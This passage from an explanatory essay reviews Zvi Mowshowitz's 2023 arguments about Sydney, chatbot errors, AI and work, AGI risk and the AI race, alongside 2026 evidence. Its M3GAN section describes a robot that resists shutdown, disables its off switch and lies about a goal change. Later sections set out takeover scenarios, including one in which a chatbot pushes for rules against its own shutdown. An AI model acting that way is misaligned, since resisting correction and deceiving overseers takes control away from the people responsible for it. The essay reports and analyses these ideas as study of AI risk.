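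In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues intervened earlier in training, using text with different amounts of discussion about AI to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Anthropic also found, in "Teaching Claude Why", that stories of well-behaved AIs help.

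So Gwern and Mowshowitz were right that a model can pick up bad behaviour from descriptions of it. But both experiments used large amounts of text written for the purpose, whereas the articles about Sydney are a tiny part of the web. Nobody has measured how much those articles changed any later model.

### False answers

As a prospective user, Mowshowitz was bothered that he would have to check everything. He cited a test by Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, in which the chatbot answered 15 questions about recent news. The answers were timely and relevant, but 7 contained errors, typically a wrong detail mixed in with correct ones. Some references did not support the claims they were attached to. With only 15 questions, the true error rate could be from about 25% to 70%, though even 25% would be poor for a search engine.

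Diakopoulos suggested that Microsoft hire hundreds of fact-checkers to approve answers on news topics in advance. Mowshowitz thought this could not work. A language model keeps a compressed version of what it has read, with details missing, and fills in the gaps each time someone asks, so there is no fixed set of answers to check. He was more hopeful about improving how the system obtained its facts and matched them to references.

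Parakhin, in remarks quoted by Willison, said that false answers and creativity were the same thing. Microsoft could suppress both, but then the chatbot answered "I don't know" all the time or just read out the search results, which were sometimes wrong too. He thought the real fault was that the chatbot sounded so sure.

Mowshowitz believed he knew some fairly easy ways to reduce the false answers, and that he could perhaps program a few of them himself. He didn't share them, because if they worked, publishing them would speed up AI and so add to the danger, and if they didn't, they weren't worth publishing.

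## What he expected AI to do to jobs and human survival

Mowshowitz's main doubt about AI and work was whether faster tools would save anyone much time.

### Pointless work

His January 2023 post *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs* starts from a dilemma he credits to "Samo and Ben". If make-work dominates the economy, automating it won't help, because organisations will create more. Students used ChatGPT to skip homework, so New York City's schools banned it. An office worker who writes emails faster may get more meetings.

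Mowshowitz considered two accounts of how pointless requirements grow. In the first, they expand rapidly to use up any spare time or money. In the second, there is constant pressure to add slightly more of them, and people resist less when they have time to spare. If the second account is right, a fast enough improvement can outpace the requirements, much as output outgrew the population in the Industrial Revolution. He thought the second account was probably right, because people feel the benefits of good economic growth, which they wouldn't if requirements caught up at once.

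His example is tax paperwork. Suppose the authorities require 100 pages per employee, which takes ten hours, and GPT-4 cuts this to one hour. They might eventually demand 500 pages of harder forms that take ten hours even with GPT-4. But Mowshowitz guessed that thinking up the other 400 pages would take them at least a decade, and that GPT-5 would come out in the meantime.

On those figures the burden grows tenfold in ten years, which is about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years. The hours keep falling if AI doubles the speed of the work more often than that, but if AI improves once and then stops, the work goes back to taking ten hours.

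One reader objected that officials could also use GPT-4 to invent requirements, so the extra pages might not take a decade. Another doubted this would matter, since AI would fill in the extra pages too.

Mowshowitz saw three ways for requirements to keep up with AI. Governments could ban or restrict AI, but he doubted that they could police access to it. They could also set relative requirements, as in a disputed story that American regulators define a safe nuclear plant as one no cheaper than the alternatives, so that any saving has to be spent on more safety. He thought the most promising way was to require things AI can't do, which mostly means attending in person, and he expected universities and offices to make more attendance compulsory.

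Competition causes a similar problem. If AI improves everyone's application to Harvard, Harvard still admits the same number of students, and applicants probably spend about as much time on them as before. A local university that admits anyone good enough could become easier to get into.

All this depends on AI improving quickly, and Mowshowitz was "deeply skeptical" that it would improve as fast as its advocates claimed.

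### Jobs

A month later, in *AI #1*, he was more cheerful. He expected poor people to do much better with AI doctors and lawyers than with human ones charging $600 an hour. He argued that new jobs had always replaced the ones technology eliminated, and that if that didn't happen this time, labour would become cheaper while total wealth rose. People could then afford more of what they already wanted, such as child care, personal servants and string quartets. US unemployment was close to its minimum, which he took as a sign of how much work people would pay for if they could.

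Programming was his best example. Everywhere he had worked with software engineers, they had more worthwhile projects than time. He thought he would probably spend more time coding himself if AI made everyone's coding 50% faster.

This is a good argument against the idea that the amount of work is fixed, but it has little bearing on pay. Cheaper labour means lower wages for somebody, and those workers are better off only if prices fall further than their wages or they receive some of the new wealth. Mowshowitz assumed that the cost of living would fall too, but didn't say by how much.

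His doubt about speed has held up poorly for the models themselves. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour of a skilled person's time in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, on harder tasks. A 3.6-month doubling is far faster than the three-year doubling in the tax example, but METR measures the length of task a model can handle, not how fast an office processes its forms.

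Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that 25% of US establishments used AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, and estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

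US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that the rate had fallen because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year, so the low rate is weaker support for Mowshowitz than it appears.

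Young workers may be doing worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI with those in less exposed jobs. The employment gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, stresses that this doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widespread. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

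None of these figures can show whether Mowshowitz's hope or his fear was closer to the truth, because most people would stay employed in either case and the difference would be in the work they do.

The evidence on that is limited. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research in which chatbot users mostly put the time they saved into other work, and about 8% reported entirely new tasks. It also cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot reduced the time people spent on email without changing the amount or mix of their other tasks. People may spend some of the saved time resting. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) notes that leisure on the job makes workers better off but doesn't appear in productivity statistics.

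None of these studies measured whether the extra work was useful. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who compares work to a sandwich in which the bun (checking and supervision) grows while the meat (the core work) shrinks. It also quotes the writer Richard Hanania on why managers keep staff whom AI could replace. His first reason, "To have people to boss around", is very close to what Mowshowitz meant by a bullshit job.

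### The robot that would not switch off

Mowshowitz illustrates how a machine might become dangerous most fully in his review of *M3GAN*. In the film, a roboticist named Gemma builds a robot doll for her orphaned niece, Cady, and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a dog that threatens Cady, and later kills people.

His main subject is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off. An AI can resist both without being programmed to want to survive. At first the robot shuts down when Gemma tells it to. But it can't protect Cady while it is off, so as it becomes more capable it argues, then disables the shutdown mechanism, then fights. When Gemma tries to change its goal by adding herself as a second person to serve, the robot says the change worked. Mowshowitz thought it was lying, because a robot that cares only about Cady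 would expect to protect her less well with a different goal.

In *Movie Review*, Mowshowitz was answering Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had called the murders a "trivially fixable alignment failure". He cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which the law against harming people overrides the law to obey them. He argued that a robot clever enough to look after a child and follow her wishes should also be able to understand the law against harm. He added that he was not suggesting alignment in general was easy.

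Mowshowitz replied that ranking the rules doesn't help. If the first rule is to protect Cady and the second is to obey Gemma, he wrote, "Either the second law can override the first, or it can't." Nearly everything Gemma does affects Cady's safety at least slightly, so a robot that takes the first rule seriously will end up refusing all of Gemma's orders.

That works against the rules in his example, but Aaronson's top rule was to harm nobody. Mowshowitz gave this version only one sentence, saying it was easy to see why it would also fail. A better reply would have been that understanding a rule is different from being motivated by it, and Aaronson had argued only for the understanding.

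Mowshowitz also tried to explain why such a clever robot is careless enough to gloat over its victims and give people plenty of warning. He thought it had learned mostly from children, who gloat and rarely plan ahead. He offered what he called a "galaxy brain" reading as well, in which the robot plans everything, including its own destruction, to bring Cady and her aunt together.

Aaronson compared this to Talmudic exegesis, writing that with enough effort and cleverness someone could do the same whatever the film had shown. He was right about the galaxy-brain reading, which Mowshowitz himself doubted the film-makers intended. His objection is weaker against the point about shutdown, which is a definite prediction. One of Aaronson's commenters replied that if a person can justify any action as serving the robot's goal, a real AI might be able to as well.

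### Why AGI would kill everyone

In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz wrote that he lacked "the space and skill necessary" to justify his view in full. He listed the basics and referred readers to other sources, including Yudkowsky's list, for the arguments.

| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| AGI is physically possible. | None |
| An AGI of any design can have any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). | None |
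| A capable agent with almost any goal will protect itself, keep its goal and seek power (instrumental convergence). | A short argument that these things help it succeed |
| By default, such an agent kills everyone. | None |
| Nobody will align an AGI by accident. | An analogy with a moon rocket that nobody knows how to aim |
| People get only one try. | An argument that an AGI would be too fast and clever to stop |

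The third step, which *M3GAN* illustrates, is the best supported. It applies to an agent that plans ways to change the world, though, and a trained model may not be one. A commenter on Aaronson's review pointed out that developers use an objective to adjust a network during training, but the network needn't adopt that objective as its own and may just learn habits. A LessWrong reader added that an agent that cares much more about today than about 80 years from now has little reason to take over the world. Someone replied that power can be useful straight away, so the agent might gather it gradually.

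The fourth step is a large jump. An AGI could want more resources without wanting all of them, or could place some value on people. Mowshowitz asserted that almost every goal leaves no room for us, but he needed to show why.

Mowshowitz wrote that safe AGIs occupy "a space of measure zero" among possible ones, meaning that an AGI chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. But developers train a system towards what they want, so the dispute is over how well they can do that. Mowshowitz thought they did it very badly, and the weakness of safety training in 2022 was some evidence for his view.

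The claim that people get only one try depends partly on how fast AI improves. Mowshowitz expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself so quickly that people lose control within days or less. In a "soft takeoff" it improves over years, the economy grows by 10% or more a year, and people keep some influence, so they would have more chances to notice a failure and fix it. He thought a soft takeoff would still require solving "impossible-level problems", but he didn't explain why an early mistake would be fatal.

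He also described how people could lose control to a system much like Sydney that has no goals at all. A popular AI search engine gives friendlier results about people who praise it. People, and then organisations, start flattering it, critics become afraid to speak, and the flattery grows into a social movement and something like a religion. The chatbot starts calling for rules against modifying it or shutting it down, because its training leads it to predict such demands in that kind of conversation, and before long people have lost control to it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely. People would cause most of it themselves, so it requires neither the third step nor a hard takeoff.

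### OpenAI, Anthropic and the race

Mowshowitz called Elon Musk's decision to create OpenAI the most damaging bad idea about AI of all time. Musk, who founded the company with Sam Altman and others in 2015, had wanted a counterweight to Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought founding OpenAI had started the race that people worried about safety had hoped to avoid, giving each company a reason to move before it was ready. He compared the companies to monkeys fighting over who gets a poisoned banana that will kill them all.

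Microsoft's hurried launch supports the claim about haste. Its chief executive had said he was "most excited about starting a new race", and Bloomberg reported that Google was releasing AI faster in response. The claim that there would have been no race without OpenAI is harder to support, because other companies could also afford to build large models.

The case for a counterweight is that one company controlling AGI could be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly. The investor Balaji Srinivasan went further and argued that several AGIs would keep each other in check. But having several AGIs doesn't make any of them safe if nobody can align them, and Mowshowitz answered that they probably wouldn't be equally powerful and might cooperate against humans.

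He was just as doubtful about the companies' reasons for building AI. He quoted Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He also said that most of the people who built AI for the sake of safety, and "likely all of them", were fooling themselves.

OpenAI had a more serious case than Altman's joke suggests. It argued that releasing weaker systems gradually is safer than revealing a very powerful one all at once, because people can find the faults and society has time to adapt. Anthropic believed it could not solve alignment without also building advanced AI, because some problems appear only in the most capable models. It also needed products to pay for training those models.

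Anthropic's later research gives its argument some support, because studying how Claude learns good behaviour required models like Claude to experiment on. Mowshowitz could accept this and still object, since his complaint was that building such models does more harm by speeding up everyone's AI development than the research does good. Nobody has a good way to compare the two effects.

### Sydney as a warning

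Mowshowitz thought Sydney might be the best thing that could have happened. He had feared that AI systems would seem to do what people asked until they were too powerful to stop. Sydney frightened ordinary people while it was still "Mostly Harmless", and even if it had somehow started hunting down users, Microsoft could have shut it off. With luck, researchers would take the danger more seriously and learn to look for ways their systems could fail.

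He also gave reasons for doubt. Companies might add precautions that hide the symptoms, making the next warning harder to see. Others might notice only that a reckless launch had brought Microsoft a lot of attention. Excitement over both chatbots was also drawing money into AI, which he considered a disaster.

LessWrong users argued over the same question in the comments on *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* (2023). One self-described layman had expected powerful AI around 2050 until ChatGPT came out. After seeing Sydney, they expected it within five years. A more experienced reader replied that Sydney was scary only "in expected ways". In this reader's view, Sydney's insults didn't show outsiders why AI might kill everyone, and could lead them to fix the wrong problem.

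Mowshowitz's advice was modest, because he knew of no plan that would work. He told people not to work on making AI more capable and to discourage others from doing so. He approved of trying to understand existing models, as long as that didn't become an excuse for building and selling new ones. He also wanted more housing and better prospects for ordinary people, who might then think more clearly about AI. He told anyone considering violence not to use it. He expected little from regulation, because he thought the rules that passed would probably miss the real problem.

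His one practical suggestion was to penalize companies for careless releases, especially through the share price. His own figures are discouraging. Microsoft's shares fell from a high of $272 on 14 February 2023 to $258 on the 17th, a drop of about 5% (he wrote 4%). For a company worth nearly $2 trillion, that is a loss of roughly $100 billion, enough to get any executive's attention if Sydney had clearly caused it. But the shares were still up 11% for the month, against 5% for the market, while Google had lost about 10% after a mistake in a product demonstration. If investors were reacting to these events, they seemed more worried about a company falling behind than about it releasing a chatbot that threatens people.

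By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for its development to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

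All of this came more than three years after Sydney, so it is hard to credit Sydney with any of it. The signatories and executives now share Mowshowitz's worry about racing, but most of them have not taken his advice to stop. They want governments to slow all the companies together, and Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.
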